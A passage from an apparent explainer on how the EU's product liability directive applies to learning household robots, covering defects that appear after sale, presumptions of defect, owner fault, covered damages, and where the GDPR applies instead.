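| Defect that appears after sale | Maker could usually escape liability | Maker liable if the cause is software, an update or a missing safety update under its control |
| Access to the maker's evidence | Left to national law | Courts can order disclosure once a claim is plausible |

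Under the new rules, a robot's owner could claim for a single €30 glass, though few people would go to court over one. The directive does not cover damage to the robot itself. If the technology is so complex that her case is excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the robot was defective or that the defect caused the damage, provided she shows that this is likely. The presumption would help an owner who has no way to inspect a neural network, but the maker can try to rebut it.

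The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. So the maker of a household robot could not avoid liability simply by pointing out that the robot learned to drop glasses after it left the factory.

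Liability is less clear when the owner taught the robot the mistake. Courts can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. If an owner showed the robot how to put a wooden board in the dishwasher and it did the same, a court might well decide that the robot was not defective. But if she usually loads knives with the points up and the robot copies her, a visiting child could be cut. The child did nothing wrong, and a maker that sells a robot to learn household habits can foresee that some habits are dangerous. A court could reasonably expect the robot not to copy that one. These questions will remain uncertain until courts decide such cases, as will whether a remote operator's slip counts as a defect in the product.

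The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover an invasion of privacy by itself. If a company exposes recordings from someone's home, she would have to seek compensation under the GDPR instead and show that the exposure harmed her. A European whose messages ended up in Meta's database might be able to do that. The American colleague who received them generally could not use either law.
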